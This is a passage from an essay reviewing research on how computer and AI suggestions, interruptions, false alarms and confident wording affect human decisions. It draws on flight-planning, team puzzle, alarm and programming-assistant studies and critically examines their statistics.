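None of this did harm in Case 1, because all the routes were reasonable. In Case 2, the computer's help led to better routes. The storm was smaller at its southern end, which made a southern detour tempting, but there were headwinds to the south and tailwinds to the north. Four of the ten sketching pilots went south, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. Three sketching pilots never opened the wind map.

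Eight of the ten sketching pilots drew both northern and southern routes in Case 2, compared with four in the automatic group. The sketching pilots explored more but chose worse routes, because comparing two routes doesn't help much if the comparison leaves out the wind. The amount people explore is therefore not a good measure of how good their decisions are.

### The route between two storms

The researchers chose Case 3 because the program's suggestion was poor. The flight was from Cheyenne to San Antonio through scattered thunderstorms, some of which reached 43,000 feet, and the aircraft could climb to only 33,000. The program treated the forecast as certain, so it suggested an eastern route that passed between two large, severe storms and very close to the forecast position of an intense one. Summer thunderstorms in Texas are volatile, and these two might have grown and merged.

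A western route was better, but the program suggested one only if the pilot allowed light turbulence and precipitation. The automatic suggestion allowed neither. One pilot in the sketching group, three in the constraints group and four in the automatic group chose the eastern route.

Those four don't seem to have just accepted what the computer gave them. Nine of the ten automatic pilots explored more than one kind of route in detail, compared with five of the sketching pilots and three of the constraints pilots. This comparison may overstate how much more the automatic group explored, since they started with an eastern route already on the screen and presumably had to add only a western one, but nearly all of them did look for an alternative.

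One of the four compared the suggested route with the original before looking at any weather. He then examined the weather and sketched a western route of his own. When he checked that route for turbulence, the forecast showed moderate turbulence up to 29,000 feet over the last third of the flight, so he rejected it and took the computer's route. In the debriefing, he said he would prefer the western route to the one he had chosen.

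The computer gave a pilot in the constraints group the same eastern route, and he too sketched a western alternative and found moderate turbulence near its end. But he raised the altitude of that leg to avoid the turbulence, kept working on the route and eventually chose it.

Several pilots in the automatic group did what the first pilot did. Layton and colleagues identify two problems with the pilots' reasoning. The pilots rejected the western route on a single criterion, when they should have weighed all its advantages and disadvantages against those of the alternative. They then accepted the eastern route only because no other plausible option was left. They showed no sign of considering that the forecast for the storms around it might be wrong.

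The pilots therefore judged the eastern route less strictly than the western one. If they had asked what could go wrong on both routes, they would probably have thought moderate turbulence was worth accepting to stay away from two severe storms.

The suggestion may even have given the pilots the standard they used to judge routes. The computer had selected its route because it had no turbulence, and the pilots said they rejected the western one because of turbulence. Layton and colleagues don't make this connection, and the evidence for it is limited, because pilots using each of the three versions sometimes rejected a route on a single criterion.

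Making people do the planning themselves doesn't guarantee a good plan. The sketching pilot who chose the eastern route picked each navigation point by looking at the storms nearest to it, which led him step by step into the gap between the two severe ones. He never compared the whole route with a western alternative, though he said in the debriefing that the western one was clearly preferable. Another sketching pilot went all the way around the eastern side of the weather and used 24% more fuel than the western route needed.

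Layton and colleagues consider "overreliance" too shallow an explanation. The pilots searched for information but judged what they found by a narrow standard, so the classic definition of automation bias, in which a cue replaces a person's own search, doesn't fit them well either. Because they did search, the problem is hard to detect from outside. A manager who counted the alternatives each pilot explored in Case 3 would have rated the automatic group as the most diligent.

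### How strong is the evidence?

The difference between one pilot in ten and four in ten could easily be due to chance. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.30, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur about 30% of the time if the two versions had the same effect. Even with 20 pilots in each group and the same proportions, the p-value would be about 0.06. Combining the constraints and automatic groups, which compares 7 out of 20 with 1 out of 10, still gives a p-value of about 0.21.

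The researchers' own summaries are more confident than this. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a longer report on the same experiment, Smith, McCoy and colleagues write that one design "caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor flight amendment". The ratio is correct, but it compares four people with one. Layton and colleagues conclude that a design can "induce 40% of the pilots studied to select a poor flight plan". Since 10% of the sketching pilots chose that plan without a suggestion, the design could account for only about 30 of those 40 percentage points, even if none of the difference is due to chance.

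The benefit in Case 2 is uncertain too. Layton and colleagues report a significant difference across the three groups (p < 0.044), but Fisher's test comparing only the sketching and automatic groups gives p ≈ 0.09. In Case 4, the pilots' choices did not differ significantly between groups. There were fewer sensible routes, and pilots disagreed about whether to save a few minutes by going north or stay further from the storm by going south.

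The experiment gives good evidence that a computer's suggestion can change how people work and narrow what they consider, but much weaker evidence that this makes them choose worse. In Case 1, the difference in the routes pilots chose was highly significant (p < 0.004). Four of the ten sketching pilots drew routes on both sides of the storm, but none of the other 20 did.

It is also weak evidence about timing. Pilots in the automatic group saw the computer's route before they had started thinking about the problem. Those in the constraints group had to ask for one, and the ones Layton and colleagues describe in detail looked at the weather first. If seeing a suggestion early causes much of the harm, the automatic group should have done noticeably worse in Case 3, but only one more pilot in that group chose the eastern route. With groups this small, early timing could matter a lot or not at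 all.

The fixed order of the cases is another complication. The computer had already given the automatic pilots two good suggestions before it gave them the bad one. They might have been more suspicious if the bad one had come first.

In their 1997 article on brittleness, Smith and colleagues add 27 airline dispatchers, the ground staff who plan flights and share responsibility for changing them, for a total of 57 participants. *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, the NASA report on the dispatchers, describes their experiment as identical to the pilots' except for the participants. The 1997 article draws on both groups for its conclusion about the influence of early suggestions.

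The dispatchers' results make it less likely that the effect is limited to pilots. However, the dispatchers used the same program on the same four cases, so including them nearly doubled the number of participants without adding any new bad suggestions. All of the experiment's evidence about misleading advice still comes from one route between two storms.

*Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024), a paper on AI support for pilots' decisions, raises the same concern. It cites recent research that attributes inappropriate reliance partly to systems that give a complete recommendation and ignore the rest of the decision-making process. The automatic version of the flight planner worked this way, although it also gave pilots the tools to plan for themselves.

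### Anchoring, framing and fixation

Psychologists have several names for how a first suggestion can influence later thinking. Three are easy to confuse, and the pilots' behaviour helps tell them apart.

Anchoring means staying too close to the first value one sees. A person who hears a figure of 100 and thinks it is too high might adjust to 90 when the right answer is 50. The closest example in the experiment is Case 1, where pilots could adjust their distance from the storm. The computer's route left a small margin, and 18 of 20 pilots kept it exactly, while most of the sketching pilots chose a larger one. The 18 may never have thought about the margin, so this isn't clear evidence of anchoring. A proper test would be to show some pilots a route close to the storm and others a route further away, then check whether the second group's final routes were also further away.

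Framing here means adopting someone else's way of seeing the problem. In Case 3, the program represented the weather as a map of places to avoid and the forecast as a fact, which made the gap between the two storms look like a safe corridor. A pilot who thought of the forecast as a guess would have seen two storms that might merge. Pilots can adopt the computer's framing and still reject its route, for example by looking for other gaps in the same forecast.

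Fixation means failing to leave a first solution. The automatic pilots in Case 1 look fixated, since only one of the ten explored a second specific route in detail. They look less fixated in Case 3, because nine of the ten explored another kind of route, though some of them then came back. The sketching pilot who ended up between the storms is a better example. Although going east was his own idea, he committed to it early and never reconsidered.

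A remedy for one of these problems may do nothing for the others. Layton and colleagues suggest having the computer show the best route on each side of a storm. This might prevent pilots from fixating on the first route, but the researchers warn that pilots might then fixate on the set of routes and miss a better one outside it. And if both routes come from a program that treats the forecast as certain, the pilot still has the wrong frame. Other designs have the person form a judgement before seeing any advice, or have the computer critique the person's own plan.

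The experiment wasn't designed to separate the three effects, and more than one may have influenced the same pilot. Framing probably explains the most in Case 3, because it accounts for why pilots who drew a better route didn't recognise it as better.

### Suggestions to a team

Pilots and doctors often work in teams, and an interjection that everyone hears can influence the whole team at once. Teammates may then fail to notice what one person has missed.

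*Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2024) tested this with 69 people in 20 teams of three or four. Each team had 40 minutes on a video call to solve a puzzle about cursed treasure chests. The chests contained gems and unfamiliar symbols, and the team had to work out the hidden rule behind each curse. For example, a chest had the "octopus curse" if its gems were not touching.

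A voice called the AI Puzzle Master broke in every five to seven minutes with a clue. It was really a set of recordings, so it couldn't answer questions or react to what the team was doing. Half the teams heard helpful clues, for example that the octopus rule involved the separation between the gems. The other half heard useless or wrong clues, for example that the rule involved the gems' sizes. Within each half, some teams heard a human voice and others a robotic one.

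The clues changed what the teams talked about. *Collective Attention in Human-AI Teams* (Zvelebilova, Savage and Riedl, 2024), an earlier account of the experiment, reports that people were 1.5 times as likely to discuss something the assistant had mentioned as something it hadn't. The unhelpful clues had this effect too, although people who heard them rated the assistant as significantly less trustworthy and less intelligent. Overall, 77% of participants disagreed that the assistant was part of their team.

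A team naturally discusses a new clue, and this may be sensible, since it can't tell whether gem size matters without looking at the gems' sizes. But this means distrust gives only limited protection. Even people who don't believe a suggestion have to think about it, at least briefly, to evaluate it, and during that time they aren't considering other ideas.

The assistant also influenced the words people used. In the first 15 minutes, one team mentioned the gems seven times and called them "diamonds" every time. Then the assistant gave an unhelpful clue that included the word "gems". The clue confused the team, but they used the word "gem" the next eight times they mentioned them.

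Five minutes later, the assistant told this team that the octopus rule depended on the size of the gems, which contradicted a pattern they had started to see. One member suspected that the clues were meant to mislead them, but another replied, "We have to trust the Puzzle Master."

Across all teams, use of the assistant's terms for the curses rose by about 6 percentage points after it mentioned them. With a human voice, the rise was about 15 points when the clues were helpful and 11 when they weren't, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. With a robotic voice, it was about 6 points when the clues were helpful and roughly zero when they weren't. Riedl and colleagues write that teams with an unhelpful assistant resisted its terms, but their estimates support this only for the robotic voice.

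They also report that these teams adopted the assistant's terms for less important objects, and take this as a sign that the influence is automatic. However, they tracked only two such objects, gems and symbols, and the assistant never mentioned symbols. The finding therefore depends on whether people said "gems", a word they might naturally have used without the assistant.

People can adopt someone's word for a thing without accepting their theory about it. A team can say "gem" and still reject the idea that size matters. Riedl and colleagues' other experiment illustrates the distinction between words and ideas. They had 97 people answer customer complaints with help from ChatGPT, which they had instructed to be either empathetic or formal, and then interviewed each person face to face. Each interview remark shared an average of 3.00 words with what that person's version of the chatbot had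 written, and 2.79 with what the other version had written for someone else. The difference was statistically significant but amounts to about one extra shared word in every five remarks.

The researchers also asked these people to write down, before and after using the chatbot, what strategies a customer service team should adopt. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly (p = 0.442). The answers were short and varied a lot, so the test could have missed a modest effect. Still, the experiment gives better evidence that people picked up the chatbot's vocabulary than that they adopted its approach to the work.

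In the puzzle experiment, a survey asked team members whether they agreed on matters such as the team's strategy. Teams with an unhelpful human voice agreed least, while those with an unhelpful robotic voice agreed strongly. Riedl and colleagues suggest that a robotic voice is easier to treat as an outsider, which brings the human members closer together. This is plausible, but each condition had only five teams, and the reported p-value of 0.041 doesn't match the F-value. An F-value of 5.5 with 3 and 65 degrees of freedom corresponds to a p-value of about 0.002.

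These results don't show that the misleading clues made teams worse at the puzzle. Riedl and colleagues don't compare how many curses the teams solved in each condition. The team that switched from "diamonds" to "gems" ran out of time, but the puzzle was hard, and most teams didn't solve all of it. Every team also had an assistant, so the study has no unaided teams for comparison.

The most likely harm is lost time. A team that spends five of its 40 minutes comparing the sizes of gems has less time to find the real rule, even if nobody believes the clue.

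## What interruptions and false alarms cost

An interruption can lower performance even when the person rejects its content. Suppose a nurse is setting up an infusion when an alert warns of possible sepsis in another patient. She checks that patient, finds nothing wrong and goes back to the infusion. She has rejected the alert, but checking it took several minutes, and she now has to remember whether she had already set the pump.

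### Losing one's place

An interruption like this has four stages:

1. The alert captures her attention, and she stops what she was doing.
2. Her memory of the current goal ("set the pump next") starts to fade, because she is no longer using it.
3. She assesses the alert, which may take a glance or a walk down the corridor.
4. She resumes the task, for which she has to recall or work out where she was.

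Most of the lost time goes into assessing the alert and resuming the task. A person can make errors at either stage, by misjudging the alert or by resuming at the wrong step.

Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014), in *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, tested how short an interruption can be and still send people back to the wrong step. They had 300 students work repeatedly through seven steps in the order of the letters in UNRAVEL. Each step required a simple choice about some characters on the screen. At U, students reported whether a character was underlined or italic, and at R, whether one was red or yellow. Nothing on the screen showed which step came next. After every six steps or so, a box replaced the task, and students had to type a few characters into it before continuing.

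| Interruption | Average length | Wrong step immediately afterwards | Wrong step on the following four trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing four characters | 4.4 seconds | 5.8% | 1.8% |
| Typing two letters | 2.8 seconds | 4.3% | 2.0% |

The longer interruptions caused about one extra error per 25 interruptions, and the shorter ones about one per 43. The effect was gone by the second step.

A supervisor watching the students for hesitation or general sloppiness would have missed the problem. After the longer interruptions they took 3.04 seconds over the next step instead of 2.73, and after the shorter ones they didn't slow down. They performed whichever step they chose as accurately as usual.

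Most errors were off by a single step. After the longer interruptions, students were more likely to repeat the step they had just done than to skip one, whereas in uninterrupted work they were more likely to skip. Someone giving medicines could give a double dose by repeating a step or miss a dose by skipping one.

The shorter interruptions lasted no longer than an ordinary step, yet students lost their place much more often after them, so fading memory can't be the whole explanation. Altmann and colleagues suggest that concentrating on one step keeps the next one ready in memory, and that even a very short interruption removes this support by drawing attention away from the task.

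### Interruptions that cost little

The UNRAVEL task was close to a worst case, since students had only their memory to help them keep their place. A nurse who is interrupted can get some help from a half-filled syringe or a ticked checklist. Earlier experiments, many of which used screens with more information, mostly found that interruptions slowed people down without causing more errors. In some tasks, interruptions reduce errors, for example by breaking up monotonous work.

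Mannem, Macke and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Cost of Interruptions in Human-Robot Teaming*, found almost no loss of performance from interruptions. Their 30 participants each memorised ten words, then walked to one of several stations to write them down. On the way, a robot asked where they were going so that it could fetch the right pen. The exchange took about five seconds, roughly as long as the longer interruptions in the UNRAVEL experiment.

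Participants recalled 75.3% of the words when the robot asked nothing. When it asked a question, they recalled between 74.9% and 75.8%, depending on the question's wording and timing and the robot's distance. Only one of 27 comparisons was significant, about the number expected by chance. In that comparison, the share of written words that were correct fell from 97.9% to 95.7% when the robot asked from five metres away.

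The design could have hidden a modest harm from the interruptions. Each person did only one trial without a question, and it always came first, so practice might have improved the later trials enough to offset that harm. The questions were also sincere and relevant to the shared job, so the study did not test misleading ones.

Still, it is reasonable to expect the two experiments to differ, because a student halfway through UNRAVEL has to know which step comes next, while someone recalling a list of fruits doesn't need to know which fruit comes next. In *The effect of interruption on the decision-making process*, interrupting people while they gathered information for a choice did not worsen their choices overall, which also fits this pattern. Brief interruptions seem to do most harm in procedures where the person has to keep track of the order.

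How much an interruption annoys people is a poor guide to how much it harms their performance. In a study by Mannem and colleagues, participants rated a robot as less helpful when it asked questions, but they remembered words just as well.

### Why a misleading interruption costs more

The nurse can see at once that an on-screen notice about staff parking has nothing to do with her patients. Closing it takes a few seconds, and she may lose her place. A false sepsis alert takes longer to deal with because it might be true, so she has to check the patient. If closing the parking notice takes three seconds and checking the patient takes two minutes, the false alert takes forty times as long, even though she reaches the right conclusion about both.

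A plausible false alert wastes more time than an absurd one. A nurse can immediately dismiss an alert that a patient's temperature is 400 degrees as a sensor fault, but has to check a reading of 39 degrees with a thermometer.

A misleading alert can also leave people with a wrong idea. The puzzle teams that Riedl and colleagues studied kept discussing what the assistant had mentioned, even when they rated it untrustworthy. Similarly, a nurse who has just ruled out sepsis after a false alert may give too much weight to the next small sign of it and too little to signs of something else.

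In the UNRAVEL experiments, it made no difference whether students typed digits or letters from the task itself. Neither asserted anything for the students to check or believe, so the result doesn't show that misleading interruptions do no extra harm. None of these experiments compares a misleading interruption with an irrelevant one of the same length and loudness. Checking a misleading claim almost certainly takes extra time, but any harm from the leftover idea is more speculative.

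### Why most alarms for rare events are false

False alarms are common even in good systems. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people and machines detect events in noisy data, explains why. Imagine a monitor that gives each patient a risk score and sounds an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. Patients in danger tend to have higher scores, but some safe patients score highly too. So at any threshold, the monitor will sometimes sound for a safe patient (a false alarm) or stay silent for one in danger (a miss).

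Lowering an alarm's threshold catches more patients in danger but also causes more false alarms. Designers of safety-critical systems usually prefer a low threshold, because a missed emergency is much worse than an unnecessary check.

Suppose that 1% of patients are in danger, that the monitor detects 90% of them, and that it sounds a false alarm for 5% of the rest. For 10,000 patients, the results are:

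| | In danger | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Silence | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms are true, or about 15%. In general, if b is the share of cases that are dangerous (the base rate), h the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then:

share of alarms that are true = hb / (hb + f(1 − b))

The monitor classifies 95% of patients correctly, yet 85% of its alarms are false, which may surprise a hospital that buys it for its accuracy. Safe patients outnumber those in danger by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces more alarms than all the real emergencies do.

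Now suppose the designers lower the threshold, so that the monitor detects 98% of patients in danger but sounds a false alarm for 15% of safe ones. It catches eight more patients and raises 990 more false alarms, or about 124 for each extra patient caught. The share of alarms that are true falls to 6%.

This could be worthwhile if the eight patients would otherwise have died and each false alarm takes a minute. But this assumes that staff respond to the true alarms as well after 1,485 false ones as after 495.

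Moving the threshold can't solve the problem by itself. With the same patients, for half the alarms to be true while the monitor still detects 90% of those in danger, the false-alarm rate would have to drop from 5% to about 0.9%. Making half the alarms true therefore requires either a better monitor or using it only for patients at higher risk.

### Compliance and reliance

People can depend on an alarm system in two ways. Compliance is acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance is resting or attending to something else when it is silent. A nurse who runs to the bed at every alarm shows high compliance, and one who never looks at the monitor until an alarm sounds shows high reliance.

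In the example above, an alarm is true only 15% of the time, but silence is correct for all but 10 of 9,415 patients, so a nurse has good reason to be sceptical of the alarms and still trust the silence. More generally, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and misses should reduce only reliance.

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested whether people behave this way. In the experiment, 32 students used a joystick to keep a marker on a target while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a key when the gauge went out of its safe range, which happened in half of the 80 trials.

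One group had no aid, and another had a spoken alarm that was always right. The alarms for the other two groups were right in 60% of trials. One gave 32 false alarms but missed none of the 40 failures, and the other missed 32 failures but gave no false alarms. The experimenters told students which kind of error to expect.

| Aid | Detection score (higher is better) | Average response time, all failures | Average response time when a true alarm sounded |
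|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.03 | 0.82 s | 0.91 s (same trials, no alarm) |
| Always right | 3.20 | 0.42 s | 0.41 s |
| Gives false alarms | 2.04 | 1.91 s | 1.69 s |
| Misses failures | 2.61 | 0.88 s | 0.37 s |

The detection score measures how well students distinguished failures from normal gauge readings. Although the two aids had the same overall accuracy, students whose aid gave false alarms did significantly worse than those with no aid, in both detection and speed. Students whose aid missed failures didn't differ significantly from the unaided group on either measure.

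Misses affected reliance but not compliance, as expected. Students who knew that their aid missed failures watched the gauge themselves and caught about 95% of the failures it missed. When it did sound, they responded at once. (Other experiments have found that misses can reduce compliance too, though less than false alarms do.)

False alarms reduced both. Students responded slowly to true alarms, and they also steered the joystick badly before any alarm had sounded. Their average tracking error in these periods was 243, far higher than the averages reported for the unaided group (98) and the group with the perfect aid (131), though those two figures seem to have been swapped. These students were apparently watching the gauge when they could have left it to the aid, which never missed a failure.

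Dixon and colleagues suggest three reasons. The frequent alarms may have disrupted the joystick task directly. False alarms are easier to notice than misses, so they may have made students distrust the aid in general. Or the students may have looked at the gauge early to judge the next alarm faster.

The last explanation makes the students' behaviour look fairly sensible. The aid sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, and only 40 of those alarms were true. A student who is almost certain to hear an alarm within seconds, and knows it is only slightly more likely to be true than false, has a good reason to check the gauge beforehand. False alarms might reduce reliance less on a real ward or flight deck, where alarms are much less frequent.

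In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues used eye tracking to record where pilots looked while they flew simulated drones. Dixon and colleagues report that frequent false alarms drew the pilots' attention towards the gauges and away from their other tasks, although the statistical evidence was weak.

### Can alerts mislead people who ignore them?

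Alert fatigue is a decline in people's responses to alerts after they have seen many that didn't matter. If 85% of alarms are false, dismissing them may even seem sensible. One could object that people who learn to dismiss most alerts can't be misled much by wrong ones.

The objection has some force, because an alert that someone closes unread can't change their diagnosis. But people don't ignore every alert. In the prescribing experiment, students withheld safe drugs after false alerts.

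Dismissing an alert is also an interruption. In the UNRAVEL experiment, typing two letters doubled the rate of sequence errors, even though it took 2.8 seconds and, much like closing a pop-up, required no thought about what the letters meant. As a rough illustration, if each of the monitor's 495 false alarms raised the chance of a sequence error by the same 2.3 percentage points, they would cause about 11 extra errors. The true figure would depend on what the staff were doing at the time and whether they could see where they had left off.

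More seriously, the habit can carry over to correct alerts. In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, students who had heard many false alarms took 1.69 seconds to respond to true ones, while students with no alarm noticed the same failures in 0.91 seconds. The first group was presumably slower because they stopped to check whether the alarm was true. *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence* (2016), a doctoral dissertation, argues that false alarms reduce compliance by lowering trust.

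This is good evidence that false alarms slow people down, but weak evidence that they make people dismiss true ones. The students accepted 93% of the true alarms, compared with 96% for those with a perfect aid. Each group had only eight students, they used the aid for less than an hour, and more than half of the alarms they heard were true. The experiment can't show how many alarms a nurse would dismiss after years of mostly false ones. She might well dismiss many more than the students did, and people in some other experiments ignored alarms altogether.

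A delay of 0.8 seconds could matter to a pilot close to the ground. On a hospital ward, a delay would matter only if it lasted minutes, which is possible when checking an alarm means walking to another room.

### AI assistants that speak unasked

Most AI assistants wait for a request, but developers have begun to build ones that offer help unprompted. Pu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Assistance or Disruption?*, built such an assistant for programmers using GPT-4, now an old model. Eighteen computer science students each did three programming tasks with three versions of it. The first only answered requests. The second also sent messages and edited code without being asked. The third did the same but had a moving cursor to show students what it was working on.

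Students took about 17 minutes per task, with no significant difference between the versions, although Pu and colleagues conclude that the assistants that spoke unasked increased efficiency. Students did spend less time interpreting each response from those assistants, about 19 or 20 seconds instead of 35.

Students also found the request-only version the least disruptive. On a seven-point scale, they rated its disruption 1.6, compared with 4.6 for the unprompted version and 3.8 for the one with the cursor. The cursor may have reduced disruption, but the difference between 4.6 and 3.8 wasn't statistically significant.

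The assistants intervened unasked 398 times. Students engaged with 53% of these interventions, ignored or failed to notice 35%, and found 12% disruptive. This is a much better reception than we would expect from the objection about ignored alerts, though students trying a new tool for half an hour may be unusually patient.

*Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026) followed professional programmers for longer, recording 229 interventions over five days of ordinary work. Fifteen programmers answered its surveys. Their rate of engagement with the suggestions stayed stable, which the study presents as a sign that repeated exposure didn't make the suggestions less useful. However, active users fell from 18 on the first day to 8 on the fifth. Those who tired of the assistant may have stopped using it, so the stable rate is weak evidence against alert fatigue.

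These programmers took 45 seconds to respond to unprompted suggestions and 101 seconds to respond to ones they had asked for, partly because more of the unprompted suggestions were patches, which they could apply with a click. The study timed only suggestions that people accepted or copied. Accepting code quickly saves time if the code is right, but it could also mean that the programmer didn't read it carefully. Only 27% of the programmers rated the assistant's suggestions as reliable, and the study didn't measure the quality of the resulting code.

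### Good and bad moments to interrupt

Both programming studies found that the moment of an interruption made a large difference to how people received it.

| Study | When the assistant spoke | Share of interventions engaged with |
|---|---|---|
| Pu and colleagues | After a change to several lines at once, such as a paste | 73% |
| Pu and colleagues | After the programmer wrote a comment in the code | 69% |
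| Pu and colleagues | After the programmer ran the program | 67% |
| *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* | After the programmer saved a finished set of changes | 52% |
| *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* | After an unclear request to the AI | 46% |
| *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* | After the programmer declined an AI edit | 31% |

The percentages aren't comparable between the two studies, because one counted people who responded to or used the help and the other counted people who opened it. Within each study, the best moments to offer help mostly came just after someone had finished a piece of work. This makes sense given the UNRAVEL results, because a programmer who has just saved a set of changes has no half-finished sequence to remember. The programmer is also probably about to review the work.

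In the second study, the worst time to intervene was just after a programmer had turned down an AI edit. Programmers dismissed 62% of these interventions, and one said they felt "like advertisement". Students often welcomed help after writing a comment, but some had only meant to leave a note for themselves, and the assistant's response disrupted them.

Pu and colleagues report that debugging accounted for 26% of students' interactions with the assistant but only 7% of disruptions, perhaps because a programmer with a failing program wants help. A third of all disruptions happened while students were implementing their plans in code, more than in any other phase, but this phase also accounted for 38% of interactions, so it wasn't unusually prone to disruption.

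A user who goes inactive may be free to take a suggestion or may be concentrating. Pu and colleagues had their assistant offer help after 30 seconds of inactivity, on the theory that an idle programmer has attention to spare, but students said they were usually thinking hard at those moments.

Yet help triggered by idle time worked better in *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (Luo, Caetano and colleagues, 2026). The 66 participants solved sliding-block puzzles, with help either on request or after a period of inactivity they had chosen. They performed about equally well either way but viewed the AI more positively when the help came automatically. Letting people set the delay probably explains some of the difference from Pu's result. The quality of the help may also explain some of it, because the puzzle assistant always found the shortest solution and was never wrong.

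Some warnings can't wait for a convenient moment, but an assistant can still choose which ones to give. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026) tested spoken alerts in a time-critical task with 114 participants. When the assistant chose alerts according to what each person needed to know, participants handled 85.8% of critical problems correctly, compared with 78.5% in the baseline condition. Those who knew the least about the situation beforehand improved the most. Choosing alerts this way helps because telling people what they already know takes up their attention without informing them.

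In a group, one interruption takes up everyone's time. *Socratic* (2025), a study of an AI coach that interrupts teamwork to correct it, accounts for this by subtracting a penalty for the coach's interventions from the team's score. It reports that the coach improved teamwork even with this penalty. The programming studies would be easier to interpret if they had used a similar measure.

Groups may also resist an assistant better than individuals do. Daryanto, Wilhelm and colleagues (2026) found in *Human-Human-AI Triadic Programming* that 20 students relied less on AI-generated code when they worked with a human partner as well as the AI. The effect was strongest when both partners shared one assistant, and students said they used it more responsibly because their partner was watching. The paper also cites research by Houde and colleagues in which an AI could inspire a group discussion but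 frustrated people when it dominated.

Developers are now trying to teach assistants when to stay quiet. *ProACT* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,244 points in group conversations, half calling for an intervention and half for silence. It reports that an assistant performs better if it first looks for a specific problem, such as a forgotten constraint or an argument that keeps repeating, and speaks only if it finds one. But a language model judged the results, so they don't show whether real groups would get more done.

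Better timing makes an interruption less disruptive, but it doesn't make the content more accurate. None of these studies tested whether wrong suggestions do more harm at good moments or bad ones. Programmers are more likely to take up a suggestion when they have just finished some work and are ready to review it, and that presumably includes bad suggestions. Good timing could therefore make a misleading assistant more persuasive as well as less disruptive.

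## How confident wording makes wrong advice persuasive

People who need advice usually can't check it on the spot, so they go partly by how sure the adviser sounds. This works reasonably well with colleagues. Someone who says "it's definitely the left valve" is more likely to have looked at the valve than someone who says "the left one, I think." Confidence is informative as long as it rises and falls with accuracy. If a source sounds equally sure whether its advice is right or wrong, people who go by its tone will follow the wrong advice as readily as the right advice.

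### Two advisers with the same record

In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) had college students compare two fictional financial advisers who had estimated how likely various stocks were to rise. One was reasonably well calibrated, while the other gave more extreme probabilities than the results justified. According to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), each adviser judged 24 stocks and both got the same number right, but two-thirds of the students would rather have hired the overconfident one.

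Students also thought the more confident adviser had made more correct predictions. Price and Stone call this the confidence heuristic, meaning that people assume a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often.

A third of the students didn't follow the heuristic. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that reflective thinkers can reverse it, rating moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. This makes sense for predicting something like the stock market, where anyone who claims to be 95% sure probably doesn't understand the problem.

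### What an exposed error costs

Confidence can make an adviser less credible when people find out that the adviser was wrong. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, studied this with courtroom witnesses in two experiments, which Jarrett (2007) describes in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*. In the first, 48 students read a transcript in which a key witness was either certain or unsure. The students found the certain witness more credible, unless the transcript also revealed that the witness had got the time of a theft wrong by an hour and a half. In that case, they found the certain witness less credible than the unsure one.

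In the second, 103 people compared two witnesses who disagreed about a car accident. At first, they believed the confident witness. After learning that both had made a mistake about something else that day, they found the unsure witness more credible.

MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney argue that people treat confidence as a valid cue only until they have evidence of how well a source's confidence matches its accuracy. A witness who was unsure and made a mistake had at least warned listeners that the testimony might be wrong.

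Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, tested the idea with real incentives. They asked 184 people, mostly students, to estimate strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs. After each estimate, a fictional adviser named a ten-pound range and said how likely it was to be correct. Some advisers averaged 95% confidence and others 30%. For the first five photographs, the adviser was either always right or always wrong, and participants learned the true weight each time.

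| Adviser | Average credibility rating |
|---|---|
| Confident and right | 4.00 |
| Unsure and right | 3.67 |
| Unsure and wrong | 2.84 |
| Confident and wrong | 2.23 |

Exposed errors therefore damage a confident adviser's reputation more. But these ratings measure reputation, and people can think poorly of an adviser and still follow the advice.

### How far advice moves people

Sah and colleagues measured influence separately, using a standard quantity called the weight of advice:

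weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that they adopted it completely. For example, someone who first guesses 150 pounds, hears 200 from the adviser and settles on 180 has given the advice a weight of 30/50, or 0.6. (Sah and colleagues ignored minus signs, so their version also counts a move away from the advice as influence.)

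Suppose the stranger really weighs 160 pounds, so that the first guess was only 10 pounds off and the advice was 40 pounds off.

| Weight of advice | Final estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 160 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 170 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 180 | 20 |
| 0.93 | 196.5 | 36.5 |

Even this bad advice helps a person who gives it a little weight, because it errs in the opposite direction from their first guess. If they give it a weight above 0.4, their final estimate is worse than their first guess. Confident wording can therefore do harm just by making people move too far toward the advice.

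In the first study, accurate advisers had an average weight of 0.84 and inaccurate ones 0.54, while confidence did not significantly affect the weight. When their errors were exposed, confident advisers lost more credibility than less confident ones, but not measurably more influence.

The second study, with 377 people, varied whether participants found out if the adviser was right. Some got this feedback free, some got none, and some could buy it with one of the lottery tickets they earned for accuracy.

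| Feedback on the adviser's accuracy | Weight given to confident advisers | Weight given to unsure advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| For a price | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |

The difference was statistically significant only where feedback cost something or didn't exist. Without feedback, inaccurate advisers were as influential as accurate ones.

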